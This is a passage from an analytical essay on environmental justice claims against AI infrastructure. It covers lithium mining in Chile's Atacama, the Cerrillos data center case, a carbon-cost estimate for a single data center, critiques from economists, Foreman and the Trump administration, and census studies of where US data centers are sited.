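### Lithium from the Atacama

In mining, the people with a claim are easier to identify. *An Elemental Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Lehuedé, 2024) traces the lithium in rechargeable batteries to the Atacama Desert in northern Chile, one of the driest places on Earth. Two companies with the state's permission, the American firm Albemarle and the Chilean- and Chinese-owned SQM, pump brine there from under a salt flat into ponds and let the water evaporate. Eighteen Lickan Antay communities live nearby, and the council that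 unites them opposes the extraction.

Jorge Ramírez, a member of the council's research team, told Lehuedé that lithium production uses almost 2,000 liters of water a second. The communities believe mineral extraction on the salt flat uses 4,100 liters a second, which perhaps includes other mining. People cannot drink this water, but the local ecosystem depends on it, and flamingos and algarrobo trees are already declining. Nobody knows how much water remains, because nobody has studied the whole basin. In 2019 an environmental court acknowledged "scientific uncertainty" on the question. Ramírez said the aquifers could take a century or more to recover. Lehuedé interviewed only three people about the salt flat, and he warns that the activists' views may not be those of their whole communities.

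Some of the Bali Principles fit this case better than others. Bali Principles 20 and 21, on Indigenous control of territory and the right to say "No," apply directly. Bali Principle 8 names extractive industries but makes them strictly liable only for greenhouse gases and the local pollutants that come with them, so it does not cover a falling water table. Bali Principle 9 is a better basis for a claim because it entitles victims of climate change "and associated injustices" to compensation, though a lawyer for the mining companies would dispute that lithium mining is closely enough associated with climate change.

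The link to AI is weaker still. Lehuedé connects lithium to AI through phones and smart speakers, which run on lithium batteries and collect data for training AI. He also notes that electric vehicles drive most of the demand for lithium. If buyers owed compensation in proportion to what they bought, carmakers would owe far more than AI companies. The Lickan Antay complaint is largely about the switch to clean energy. "We cannot be traded for the energetic transition," Ramírez said. Bali Principle 11 endorses that transition.

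### Water in Cerrillos

In 2019 residents of Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago, Chile, heard that Google planned a data center there. They read the environmental report Google had submitted and found that the site would use 169 liters of water a second in an area already short of water. That is 14.6 million liters a day, or about 180 liters for each of the district's 80,000 residents, roughly what Lehuedé says they already use. The residents' group, MOSACAT, put up a poster claiming that Google would use a year of the community's water in one day. On these figures the poster was wrong by a factor of several hundred, but it was still alarming that the site would use about as much water as all the residents combined.

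Many people in Cerrillos, especially the young, were proud that Google had chosen them. MOSACAT nevertheless got the project onto the ballot in a non-binding local vote, where 49 percent rejected it and 38 percent approved it. One member told Lehuedé that the group campaigned on water because people can imagine being unable to flush the toilet, whereas worries about digital rights sound like seeing ghosts. The dispute was about data centers in general, since AI was not central to the campaign and Google planned the site before the current AI boom.

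Fourteen residents and the municipality sued over the permit in December 2020, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos v. Evaluation Commission of the Metropolitan Region*. In February 2022 Google proposed replacing the water-based cooling towers with air-cooled equipment, according to the ruling of Santiago's environmental court (Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, 2024). The municipality and thirteen of the residents then withdrew. One resident continued the case, and on 26 February 2024 the court ruled partly in that resident's favor. It ordered the environmental agency to reassess the project's effect on the water supply, this time taking climate change into account. In September Google announced it would rework the $200 million plan, according to Reuters' *Google takes Chile data center plans back to square one* (2024), and CBS News reported a company statement that "a new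 process will start from scratch."

The court applied the preventive principle of Chilean environmental law, under which officials must rule out serious harm before they approve a project. It awarded no compensation and did not rely on ecological debt, but its reasoning about climate comes close to the Bali argument. The judges held that the agency should have considered the aquifer's vulnerability in a country suffering a long drought and highly exposed to climate change. Other countries' emissions had helped to put Santiago at risk, and a foreign company then proposed to draw on the water that remained. Someone who accepts ecological debt would say that those emissions had already harmed Cerrillos. Air cooling does not settle that complaint, because it usually takes more electricity than evaporative cooling, and the extra power may add carbon.

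Residents on the northern edge of Santiago have since failed to stop an Amazon data center. They argued that the site would need a high-voltage power line and that the permit ignored it. In April 2026 the environmental authorities let the project go ahead and said that any plans for a line should go through a separate assessment, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Chile data center moves ahead after residents lose environmental challenge* (2026). Amazon says the center will use minimal water and energy. The Cerrillos plaintiffs could point to stated water use from a known aquifer, while the Amazon opponents objected to a line that was not part of the application.

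### A bill for one data center

The Bali coalition did not explain how to convert the debt into money, but a rough calculation is possible for a single site. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) estimates that an average US data center opening between 2024 and 2030 will cause 283,000 tons of carbon dioxide emissions and $4.9 million of local air pollution damage a year. Such a site has a capacity of about 100 megawatts. Running at two-thirds of that, as the paper assumes, it would use almost 590,000 megawatt-hours a year, and each megawatt-hour adds about half a ton of carbon dioxide at the power plants that meet the extra demand.

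Economists price a ton of carbon dioxide with the social cost of carbon. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines this as the net monetary harm to society from emitting one metric ton in a given year (Bledsoe, Homrighausen and Detrich, 2024, *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*). A federal working group had put the figure at $51 for emissions in 2020. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) raised the central value for the same year to $190, according to EPA's slides for Vermont's climate council (2024).

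At $51 a ton, the data center's carbon bill is $14.4 million a year, and at $190 it is $53.8 million, or between 2.5 and 9 cents for every kilowatt-hour the site uses. Adding the local damage brings the totals to $19.3 million and $58.7 million. The source does not specify which ton it uses, and if it is the US short ton, the carbon figures fall by about 9 percent. The estimate also assumes the 2023 power grid, but the grid may be cleaner or dirtier by 2030.

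Most of the gap between $51 and $190 comes from better science and a different way of weighing future losses. How to weigh them is partly an ethical choice. Economists reduce future losses by a yearly percentage called the discount rate, so a lower rate gives more weight to people not yet born. Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists $120 a ton at a rate of 2.5 percent, $190 at 2 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent. For the same data center, the bill would range from $34 million to $96 million. Bali Principle 27, which affirms the rights of unborn generations to a stable climate, seems to favor a lower rate.

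The choice of whose losses to count matters even more. The first Trump administration arrived at a value of about $7 a ton by leaving out damage in other countries and giving less weight to future generations, according to Common Dreams' *Is the Life of a Poor Person Worth Less*. At $7 a ton, the data center's carbon bill is $2 million, and none of it reflects harm to the people the Bali coalition had in mind.

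A fund that paid each place in proportion to its losses could use the shares Burke and his colleagues found for past US emissions. The table applies those shares to the two bills, treating their global total as exactly $10 trillion.

| Recipient | Share of damage | At $51 a ton | At $190 a ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30% | $4.3 million | $16.1 million |
| Europe | 14% | $2.0 million | $7.5 million |
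| India | 5% | $0.7 million | $2.7 million |
| Brazil | 3% | $0.5 million | $1.8 million |
| Everyone else | 48% | $6.9 million | $25.7 million |

The shares describe past damage, and future damage may fall differently. Even so, the table shows that paying by dollars lost favors rich places, which have more dollars to lose. The United States and Europe would get 44 percent of the money, while India's share, even at the higher price, would be about a fifth of a cent per person. Under Bali Principle 7, industrialized governments and corporations owe "the rest of the world," which suggests leaving rich countries out and paying the remaining $30 million or so into a common fund for poorer ones. That would be closer to the coalition's purpose, but it would no longer compensate for measured losses. The $4.9 million for local air pollution should go to the people who breathe it, but Hernandez-Cortes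 and colleagues did not identify them.

A company might offer to remove its carbon from the air later instead of paying. Burke and his colleagues calculated that if a ton stays in the atmosphere for 25 years before removal, half of the damage expected from it has already happened. So late removal would cancel only part of the debt.

All these steps are open to dispute, but economists can at least narrow the range of prices, and governments have experience distributing funds. The hardest step to justify is treating the data center's operator as the debtor.

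### The power producer's share

All of the carbon in the example comes from power plants on the grid that the AI company does not own. The plants' owners chose to burn gas or coal, sold the electricity and kept the revenue. According to this objection, the owners are liable, and charging the AI company would hold a customer responsible for its supplier's pollution.

The objection holds against strict liability, which Bali Principle 8 limits to fossil fuel and extractive industries. Charging the AI company also risks collecting several times for the same ton of emissions. Burke and his colleagues attribute $3 trillion of damage to producing and burning oil from Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. If the driller, the power plant and the data center each owed the full cost of a ton, the victims would be paid three times for the same damage. The researchers acknowledge that dividing responsibility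 between producers and consumers of fuel is a judgment call.

The objection is much weaker against Bali Principle 7, which applies to transnational corporations of every kind. The 283,000 tons are an estimate of how much more the grid emits because of the data center's demand for electricity. The AI company therefore helps to cause these emissions, and it also benefits from them, which is enough for a debt under the Mary Robinson Foundation's principle. *Expert Assessment* describes an "accountability gap" in AI, in which each actor can claim that the worst environmental impacts are somebody else's responsibility. If the power company is excused because it only met demand, and the AI company because it only bought electricity, neither has to pay the debt.

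A workable rule would charge each ton once. The simplest place to do that is the power plant, whose owner would add the cost to the price of electricity. The AI company would then, in principle, pay its share without anyone having to prove it liable. But utilities often spread their costs over all their customers, so households could end up paying part of an AI company's debt. That is a good reason to bill the largest new users directly and deduct the amount from what the producer owes. A company that had paid for new wind or solar power that would not otherwise exist could fairly ask for a deduction too. A company that burns gas in its own turbines is itself the producer, so the objection does not apply.

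A deeper objection is that this argument is not specific to AI. An aluminum smelter that used the same power would owe the same amount, and data centers use less than 2 percent of the world's electricity. I think defenders of climate debt have to accept this.

A debt is still owed even if others owe more, and a rule that covered every large emitter would cover AI companies too. But this argument gives campaigners no complaint specific to AI, only a demand for a carbon charge on everyone, with the proceeds going abroad.

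### Principles for leaving technology unbuilt

Money would not satisfy everyone. The local newspaper La Batalla reported that Lorena Facuse, the mayor of Cerrillos, rejected Google's new plan even with air cooling. In the Atacama, Ramírez wants to monitor the water so that the council can hold the lithium companies to account, but some Lickan Antay elders told him there was no point in measuring while the companies kept pumping. The elders would prefer to close the ponds.

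Early writing on environmental justice and AI did not go that far. In about 2021, the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, published a guest essay by Bergmann and Solomun, *From Tech to Justice*. They argued that research on "sustainable AI" measured energy efficiency and neglected the places and people harmed. They found only one paper at the main academic conference on fairness in computing that mentioned sustainability, climate or environmental impact. Their proposals included environmental justice assessments written by the people affected, community benefits agreements, and employee resolutions at companies such as Amazon. All of these are conditions on building, much like the NAACP's.

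Sanjana Paul, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further in *Principles for Environmental Justice in Technology* (Paul, 2025), which sets out 17 principles, the same number as in 1991. She had co-founded Earth Hacks, whose Environmental Justice in Tech Project collected examples of just and unjust technology, and had complained in *A Call to Action for Environmental Justice in Tech* that environmental justice and technology circles barely overlapped. She writes that the principles drew on the 1991 text and came out of "dialogue with communities, technologists, and scholars". She does not name the participants or explain how they settled the wording, so the list lacks the standing that the 1991 Principles got from the delegates who debated and adopted them.

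Paul also turns the principles into twelve questions under four themes:

- **Power:** whether a technology is anti-racist and anti-colonial, whether communities can refuse it, and who decides.
- **Innovation:** whether everyone has the means to shape it, and whether its makers have prepared for unintended consequences.
- **Nature:** whether it regenerates ecosystems or depletes them, and whether its makers clean up past harm.
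- **Access and repair:** whether its designs are open, whether people share its burdens and benefits equally, and whether it supports self-determination.

Two of the 17 principles support a right to refuse technology. One "empowers those who wish to live without certain technologies" and adds that corporate technology should not interfere with traditional Indigenous ways of living. The other limits technology to places where it is appropriate and benefits the local community; otherwise it "is not deployed." In her conclusion, Paul asks whether construction is always the most ethical response and calls for computing to become "a site of principled refusal."

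Paul does not say how far the right to live without a technology extends. At its narrowest, it protects a person who does not want to use AI from an employer or a welfare office that requires it. A broader version lets a community keep a data center off its land, which the deployment principle supports. The broadest would let people stop a technology anywhere, because its carbon emissions affect them wherever they live. Paul does not claim this, but she says that burdens and benefits must be shared equally. No large AI system could meet that standard today, and few could meet the demand for open-source designs.

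Paul does not oppose AI as such. In an essay with Camille Minns in *Upgrading Environmental Innovation for the 21st Century*, she criticized its water use but supported using it to predict power demand and find faults in the grid. She describes the 2025 principles as a provocation, "a compass rather than a map," and suggests that funders could require community consent before they award a grant. Read that way, the principles put the burden on builders to show that a project is worth having before anyone discusses its cooling system.

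### Refusing on behalf of others

The most serious objection to a right of refusal is that it affects people who had no part in the decision. When one town turns a data center away, the developer may build in a poorer town that needs the money and has fewer lawyers. If AI services become scarcer or more expensive, people who might have gained from them also lose, including patients, students and small businesses in poor countries. A veto can therefore violate Paul's own principle that just technology never empowers one group at another's expense.

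Part of this objection can be answered well. Wanting a service does not entitle anyone to another community's water, so Cerrillos wrongs nobody by keeping its aquifer, even if a user in another country has to wait longer for a response. The concern about displacement can also be partly answered. If only well-organized towns can refuse data centers, companies will build them in towns that cannot, as happened with waste sites. That is a reason to give every town the same right, since companies would then have to offer terms that some community would accept freely.

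The reply works only for the communities whose land and water a project would use. It does not support stopping a technology everywhere, because people who object to AI have no authority over a town that wants a project. Someone who wants less AI built overall needs to make a different argument, about total emissions, to a government that can limit them. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues attribute about 97 percent of the projected growth in data center emissions to how much companies build, and only about 3 percent to where they build it. A refusal that sends a project to the next county spares the neighbors its noise and its demand for water, but it does almost nothing to reduce the emissions that affect a farmer in India.

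## The case against extending the principles to AI

Few critics of the campaigners' case deny that data centers cause harm. Some would rather tax or regulate the harm, and others think it too small to deserve so much attention. The Trump administration objects to policies that take race into account, and the data center industry warns that towns that reject projects may end up poorer.

### A price on the damage

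The owner of a gas-fired power plant sells the electricity, while other people breathe the exhaust. Economists call this external damage because the party causing it does not pay for it, and their usual remedy is to charge that party. If the charge per ton equals the harm per ton, the owner will cut every ton that is cheaper to avoid than to pay for. Emission standards are blunter and limit what each smokestack may release. A full-cost tariff applies similar thinking to electricity by making a data center, rather than nearby households, pay for the power lines and plants it needs. Regulators can use any of these instruments without knowing the race or income of the people downwind.

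The journalist Matthew Yglesias argues in Slow Boring's *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* that most of the hostility to data centers is overblown but that their carbon emissions are a legitimate complaint. He would tax them at the global social cost of carbon and penalize American companies that use untaxed data centers abroad. Voters hate carbon taxes because they don't want to pay more, but they also dislike data centers, so he thinks this tax might pass.

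Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimated how large such a charge would be. He matched about 2,800 US data centers to the power plants in their grid regions and valued the harm from the plants' greenhouse gases and air pollution in 2025 at $24.6 billion. That is about $100 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average commercial electricity price of $134. Greenhouse gases account for about four-fifths of the total, assuming each ton of carbon dioxide causes roughly $190 in damage. At $50 a ton, the total falls to $9.9 billion.

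The table adds the damage to the price in five states, in dollars per megawatt-hour.

| State | Commercial price | External damage | Price plus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 86 | 89 | 175 |
| Virginia | 95 | 92 | 187 |
| Oregon | 106 | 66 | 172 |
| Iowa | 110 | 152 | 262 |
| Ohio | 116 | 129 | 245 |

Texas has the cheapest power of the five today. If prices included the damage, Oregon's power would be slightly cheaper because its grid is cleaner, and Oregon's advantage over Iowa would grow from $4 to $90. A company that paid these prices would have a reason to build in cleaner places, pay for new clean power, or build less.

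Pricing also treats people more equally than its critics sometimes allow. Muller puts the same value, about $10 million, on every death from fine particles, whatever the victim's age or income. For each age group in each county, his model calculates

deaths = population × baseline death rate × (1 − 1/e^(β × change in fine particles)),

where β describes how strongly particles raise the risk of dying. Because the baseline death rate is in the formula, the same pollution counts for more where people already die young. If one county's death rate is 50 percent higher than another's, the model attributes 50 percent more deaths to the same exposure, and a tax based on it would be higher too. That covers part of what campaigners mean by cumulative burden.

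A price on pollution can also help people whom a local agreement would miss. Muller estimates that local air pollution does more than $10 million in damage a year in each of Houston, Dallas and San Antonio. Even tiny increases in particulate pollution do significant harm in Los Angeles and Boston because so many people live there. A community benefits agreement with the host town would not help residents of these cities, but a tax on the power plants' pollution could reduce how much of it they breathe.

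However, the price reflects who is hurt only through those death rates. The formula counts only the particles a new source adds, so it gives no priority to people who already live beside a refinery. The model uses county averages, which hide neighborhoods in poor health when the rest of the county is healthy. Muller counts only the pollution from generating electricity for the grid, so a price based on his figures would not cover noise, water use or backup diesel generators.

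The tax also gives residents no say in whether a plant should exist, so they would still have a complaint under 1991 Principle 7. A company that pays the full charge can keep polluting the same street, and the money goes to the treasury unless legislators decide otherwise. Yglesias sees a similar problem abroad. He writes that warming falls hardest on people in the tropics and that American politics is unlikely to share AI's gains with them, but he does not propose sending them any of the tax revenue.

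These instruments also have to exist before they can do the job better. The United States has no national carbon tax, and Robert Bikel of Pepperdine University's business school described the difficulty of setting one in The Everett Herald's *AI ought to pay a price for its environmental damage*. If the rate is too low, companies treat it as a cost of business, and if it is too high, they build somewhere less strict.

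*New York Chooses Stagnation Over Smart Data Center Policy*, by the technology trade group NetChoice, offers the Ratepayer Protection Pledge as the alternative to banning construction. Under the pledge, which American Affairs dates to a White House event in March 2026, developers cover the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, judge that the pledge and new state tariffs could protect other customers, provided that legislatures and utility commissions turn the promises into rules. But they also find that public opposition comes more from concerns about resource use, quality of life and AI itself than from electricity bills alone, so many opponents would still object even if the tariffs worked perfectly.

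Pricing works best against carbon dioxide and drifting soot, whose victims are too many and too far away to negotiate. It does little for people who live next to a facility. A government can tax carbon and still give the town a say, so the economists' argument is a good reason to add a tax but not to drop the principles.

### A small share of power and water

Yglesias also thinks critics exaggerate the problem, because data centers use little land and water and cause few emissions compared with agriculture or industry. National totals support him. Muller estimates that US data centers used about 250 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 5 to 6 percent of the country's electricity. He cites an estimate that AI accounts for 15 percent of that, which would be less than 1 percent of US electricity. AI's share has probably risen since, but by the same figures, cryptocurrency mines at only 121 sites used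 20 percent of data centers' power and caused a quarter of the damage.

Data centers also account for a small share of US water use. They consumed 66 billion liters directly in 2023 and a larger amount indirectly, which together come to about seven liters a day for each American. That total is about 0.2 percent of the 322 billion gallons a day that the US Geological Survey estimated the country withdrew in 2015. The comparison understates data centers' share a little, because cities and power plants return much of the water they withdraw, while data centers evaporate theirs.

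If the harm is this small, campaigners who single out AI may do more good by working on something else. *Four Reasons New AI Data Centers Won't Overwhelm the Electricity Grid* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, places data centers "a long way down the list" of causes of recent increases in electricity prices. In Maine, for instance, it attributes most of the 2025 increase to the price of gas.

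National averages understate the effect of data centers on some communities. According to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers*, data centers use 6 percent of Washington State's energy but 37 percent of the energy in Grant County, where 45 percent of residents are Hispanic. Local hydropower can no longer meet the county's demand, so the county is adding transmission capacity, and residents say they are losing land to it. The site that Google planned in Cerrillos would have used 180 liters of water a day per resident, about 25 times the US per-resident average for all data centers combined.

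Data centers that took 37 percent of a plentiful supply might hurt nobody, so a large local share is not itself a harm. The people with a complaint are those whose land lies in the path of the new lines or whose wells depend on the same aquifer. Averaging the water use over the U.S. population does not weaken their complaint. The argument from small scale works much better against claims about the climate, because warming depends on total emissions.

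Data centers' current share doesn't show how much companies are about to add. ITIF itself counts more than 240 gigawatts of announced US data centers, which it equates to about a fifth of current electricity demand, though it argues that new supply can prevent a price spike. Muller estimates that the data centers already planned in late 2025 would add $21 billion of damage a year, nearly doubling the total. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues calculate that US data centers would use 2,086 terawatt-hours in 2030 if companies built everything they have announced. They treat that as an outer bound and cite a McKinsey projection of 606 terawatt-hours, which is still more than double Muller's figure for 2025.

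Officials can more easily influence a plant before it is built than after it has run for forty years. Yglesias describes a planner who worked out in 2019 how to reach 100 percent clean electricity in 30 years. The planner could build every planned wind farm and still miss the target because demand had grown. Campaigners who focus on a small but fast-growing industry are therefore not necessarily mistaken about its size.

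### Foreman's critique of the movement

The suspicion that environmental justice campaigners focus on the wrong problems predates the debate over AI. Christopher Foreman, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, set it out at length in *The Promise and Peril of Environmental Justice* (1998). According to the publisher's summary, the movement may harm the people it serves by "distracting attention from the many significant health hazards" they face.

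Foreman (1997), in *…And Environmental Justice for All?*, gave the example of tobacco, which killed about 47,000 African Americans a year and drew little protest from environmental justice activists. He thought the reason was political. People will march against a company that imposes a risk on them but rarely against a habit they chose. The movement was also a coalition of groups with different grievances, and ranking the hazards would have meant telling some members that theirs mattered less.

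Foreman (1998), in *The Clash of Purposes*, argued that there was little good evidence that poor and minority citizens regularly bore more environmental risk. Much of the evidence showed who lived near a site, which is a poor measure of how much of a chemical they took in. He cited a study of south Louisiana's "Cancer Alley," a corridor of petrochemical plants, in which Black residents had fewer cases of cancer than the national average in 1983–87, although more of them died of it, perhaps because of poor health care. He made an exception for lead, which clearly harmed poor Black children. He also conceded that these communities had serious environmental problems, mostly noise, odors, congestion and decay.

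Alan Ramo, a law professor who ran an environmental justice clinic, gave the best reply. In *Book Review* (2000), he pointed out that Foreman had described the flaws of the United Church of Christ's 1987 study but passed over better studies that confirmed it. One reviewer had examined 64 studies and found disparities by race or income in all but one. Ramo also thought that proximity to a hazard could be a sensible guide where nobody had measured exposure, since scientists struggle to trace the cause of a cancer that appears decades later in a small, mobile population. But he agreed that activists should explain their priorities, and suggested that they might reasonably leave tobacco to others because it already attracted plenty of money and attention.

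Martin Lewis's review, *Environmental Activism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, was more sympathetic. Lewis praised Foreman's weighing of evidence but doubted that the hazards were as insignificant as Foreman suggested, because nobody had adequately assessed most of them.

Muller's estimates can be used to apply Foreman's question to data centers. Muller estimates that air pollution from their grid electricity causes $4.6 billion of damage a year. At $10 million a death, that is roughly 460 deaths nationwide, or about 1,100 with a higher estimate of how deadly the particles are. Even the higher figure is a small fraction of the tobacco deaths Foreman cited for African Americans alone. A health campaigner in South Memphis with one year and one budget might well save more lives by helping people quit smoking than by fighting grid-powered data centers.

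However, the same ranking would put carbon dioxide well above soot, because carbon dioxide causes most of the damage. A campaigner who followed it would shift attention from the town's air to the country's power plants, but would still be working on data centers. The estimate of 460 deaths also excludes pollution from on-site turbines, which can expose nearby residents to far more pollution than a distant plant does.

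Foreman's own priorities also overlap with the complaints about data centers. *Remarks on Environmental Justice* (Foreman, 2002), his testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights, names asthma, childhood lead exposure and the poisoning of farmworkers as the health problems to tackle, and calls for environmental enforcement to reduce noise, dust and odors. Air pollution can trigger asthma, and people who live beside data centers often complain of noise. Foreman dismisses most local disputes as "not-in-my-backyard" quarrels with a racial element, but noise affects residents even in disputes of that kind.

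Foreman's charge that activists care more about political power than about health is partly true, but less damaging than he supposed. Campaigners openly seek power over decisions in Principle 7, so they are not hiding that aim behind a health claim. Foreman would be right to object if a group exaggerated a cancer risk to gain a say in decisions, but that objection doesn't apply to residents who want to know why officials kept a project secret. His critique does apply to health claims about data centers on the grid, and it is a good reason to measure exposure before claiming widespread illness.

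### Whether policy may weigh race

The Trump administration considers environmental justice review itself discriminatory. In March 2025, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin ordered the agency to close its national environmental justice office and the environmental justice divisions in all ten regions, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025). In August, the agency abolished 29 more environmental justice jobs, according to Inside Climate News' *With Latest Round of Terminations, Trump Administration Continues Dismantling EPA's Environmental Justice* (2025).

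According to the EPA, Zeldin said that voters had given the president a mandate to end "forced discrimination programs." *EPA shuts down 10 environmental justice offices, axes EJ division* (Reilly 2025) quotes his commitment to serve every American "with equal dignity and respect." Zeldin also told CBS News that the agency would "remediate these environmental issues directly," presumably meaning that it would clean up pollution without considering who lives nearby.

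Jeff Landry, now the governor of Louisiana, made the legal version of the argument when he was the state's attorney general. In a suit against the EPA, he wrote that its officials had become "social justice warriors fixated on race," as quoted in Word In Black's *Trump's EPA Shuts Down $3B Environmental Justice Program* (2025). The state said the agency's environmental justice standards effectively required Louisiana to discriminate to keep its federal funds.

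Suppose two companies want to install identical turbines, one beside a mostly white town and the other beside a mostly Black one. If the regulator scrutinizes the second more closely because of who lives there, it treats citizens differently by race. People who share the administration's view would apply the same limit to both turbines and enforce it. Foreman, who was not an ally of polluters, reached a similar conclusion about cities. He noted that nearly everyone who lives in one breathes dirtier air, and he saw no compelling reason for a "racialized" clean air policy.

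The 1991 delegates used language close to Zeldin's. In Principle 2, they demanded public policy that respects everyone, treats them justly and is "free from any form of discrimination or bias." In Principle 4, they asked for "universal protection," and they did not ask for lower pollution limits in Black towns. On a plain reading, a regulator who refused or approved a permit only because the neighbors were Black would violate Principle 2.

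The administration and the delegates disagree about what counts as bias. For the administration, a rule discriminates when it mentions race. The delegates came from a movement that also counted unintentional harm, so for them a rule that never mentions race can discriminate if it keeps sending pollution to the same people. If earlier officials put the refineries in Black neighborhoods, a company that looks only for cheap industrial land will add its turbines there. An agency that refuses to look at race cannot tell whether this is happening, so it cannot show that it serves everyone equally.

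There is good evidence that many other unwelcome land uses are more common in areas with lower incomes and larger nonwhite populations. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues cite a 2024 review of a decade of economic research that found this pattern, but they did not find it for US data centers. The Washington State researchers did find a racial disparity. The national result weakens any assumption that a given data center is an injustice by race, but it does not show that regulators should stop checking, since they would need the same data to confirm that result.

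Much of what campaigners want would still be possible under a ban on weighing race. Public data on water and energy, independent monitoring and a share in decisions would help any town, and a cumulative impact study can measure pollution, illness and poverty directly. But in the 1987 study, race predicted the location of hazardous waste facilities better than income did, so a regulator who looked only at poverty would probably miss some neighborhoods that have long had more than their share of these facilities.

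### What a refused project costs

The industry's main argument is that data centers benefit the communities that campaigners want to protect. In February 2026, the Data Center Coalition (2026), the trade association for companies that own and lease large data centers, wrote to Maryland legislators to oppose a bill that would have stopped state and local officials from approving new ones. It cited a PwC study that credited the industry with 40,560 jobs in Maryland in 2023, including 7,780 at the data centers themselves, and $646 million in state and local taxes. The coalition warned that a moratorium would put such gains at risk when the state was short of money and growing slowly, and would prevent local development authorities from pursuing investment "that they see as beneficial to their communities."

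A statewide ban conflicts with the campaigners' own principle that communities should decide for themselves, because it also binds towns that studied a project and wanted it. The same complaint arose after New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium in July 2026. In its *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the New York Building Congress accepted that the state needed guardrails but called a blanket pause "the wrong tool." Assemblyman Gray had argued for firm standards that "let willing communities decide for themselves" (New York State Assembly, *Assemblyman Gray Calls on the Governor to Veto A11560*). Maine's governor, Janet Mills, had vetoed a similar measure in April, citing jobs and tax revenue.

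Critics of the environmental justice movement use an older case to argue that its campaigns can deprive communities of jobs. In the 1990s, the chemical company Shintech faced charges of discrimination over a plant it planned in St. James Parish, Louisiana, and built a smaller one in another community instead. Reason's *Behind the Green Door* put the parish's loss at 255 jobs. That loss was real, but the figure leaves out the pollution the parish avoided.

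AI's usefulness strengthens the industry's case. Yglesias imagines a "National Cancer Shield" that protects every American from cancer as long as it receives 100 terawatt-hours of electricity. He argues that nobody would refuse to build the power plants, even if many of them burned gas. He concedes that AI does not yet cure cancer, but argues that investors would not be building data centers at this rate if AI had no economic value. Muller's rough estimate is that if AI raises US output by 0.5 percent, the damage from its electricity use would equal 2.4 percent of the gain. If AI raises output by 0.1 percent, the gain would still be about eight times the damage.

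The investors' judgment is weaker evidence than it looks, because they compare AI's earnings with an electricity price that leaves out the damage. In six of the ten states where data centers cause the most damage, the omitted damage is larger than the price itself. Muller's sums include the damage, but they combine gains and losses that belong to different people. California has 37 percent of the data processing industry's national output and 2 percent of the damage, while Virginia has less than 3 percent of the output and almost 18 percent of the damage. The cancer shield protects everyone in the country, including the people beside the gas plant, but AI's benefits are not guaranteed to reach everyone.

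Justin Pearson, a Tennessee state representative who wants xAI to shut its Memphis data center, asked in an interview with TheGrio, "what benefits are the community getting?" He said these expensive machines are in neighborhoods without broadband. He also asked why, if AI is so necessary for humankind, companies don't build it in other communities too.

The coalition's letter does not answer that, because statewide totals do not show what one neighborhood receives. Its defense of a community's freedom to choose investment is stronger. But that freedom must include the right to refuse a data center, and the industry's demand for local choice would be more convincing if the industry defended that right as readily as the right to accept one.

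## Who lives near data centers

Pearson's question about why companies don't also build in other communities assumes that they mostly choose Black or poor ones. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tested this assumption by matching lists of data centers to census records. Their numbers are mostly consistent, despite contradictory headlines. Existing data centers tend to be in cities and suburbs with a smaller share of white residents than the country as a whole, while planned ones tend to be in whiter, more rural places. The evidence that either kind goes mainly to poor neighborhoods is weak.

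### The national studies

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues compared the census tracts that contain data center campuses with the rest of the country, using 2020 census figures. Their list of 5,105 campuses came from a commercial provider, which compiled it from company announcements, permits, utility filings and satellite images. It includes sites that developers had announced by March 2026. The table gives the averages.

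| | Opened 2010–2023 | Opened 2024–2025 | Planned for 2026–2030 | Other US tracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tracts | 728 | 142 | 705 | about 84,000 |
| Median income | $95,216 | $112,908 | $91,608 | about $85,700 |
| Share in poverty | 14% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Non-Hispanic white share | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Rural share | 8% | 22% | 41% | about 23% |
| People per square kilometer | 1,534 | 610 | 383 | about 2,080 |

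These figures do not support the claim about poor communities. Host tracts have a higher median income than other tracts in all three periods, and their poverty rate is the same or lower.

The racial makeup of tracts with data centers varies by period. In tracts where data centers opened between 2010 and 2023, half the residents are non-Hispanic white, compared with 58 percent elsewhere, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The three-point gap for 2024–2025 could be due to chance because it is based on so few tracts. Tracts with planned sites are slightly whiter than the rest.

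The study's summary describes data centers as "not systematically located" in places with lower incomes, more poverty or larger nonwhite populations. That is right about income and the planned sites, but it is hard to reconcile with an eight-point gap by race over fourteen years of openings. The statement may be based on the results for single years, many of which show no statistically clear difference by race. But only about 50 tracts a year received a data center in that period, so the margin of error for a single year is almost seven points in either direction. A real gap of eight points would therefore often look like chance.

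The Multiracial Democracy Project, a research group at George Washington University's law school, reached the opposite conclusion about race in *Redlining in the Age of AI*, published on 19 November 2026. The authors, Dhanaraj Thakur and Samantha Bradshaw, matched 5,291 data centers to 81,000 census tracts, according to Gault's *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center* (2026). They found that, compared with white tracts in the same state, the odds of hosting a data center were 2.2 times as high in majority-Black tracts, 2.6 times as high in majority-Hispanic tracts, and 4.2 times as high in majority-Asian tracts.

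Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 4 percent of a state's white tracts hosted a data center, odds 2.2 times as high for majority-Black tracts would mean that about 8.4 percent of them did. That is more than twice the share, but more than nine in ten majority-Black tracts would still have no data center.

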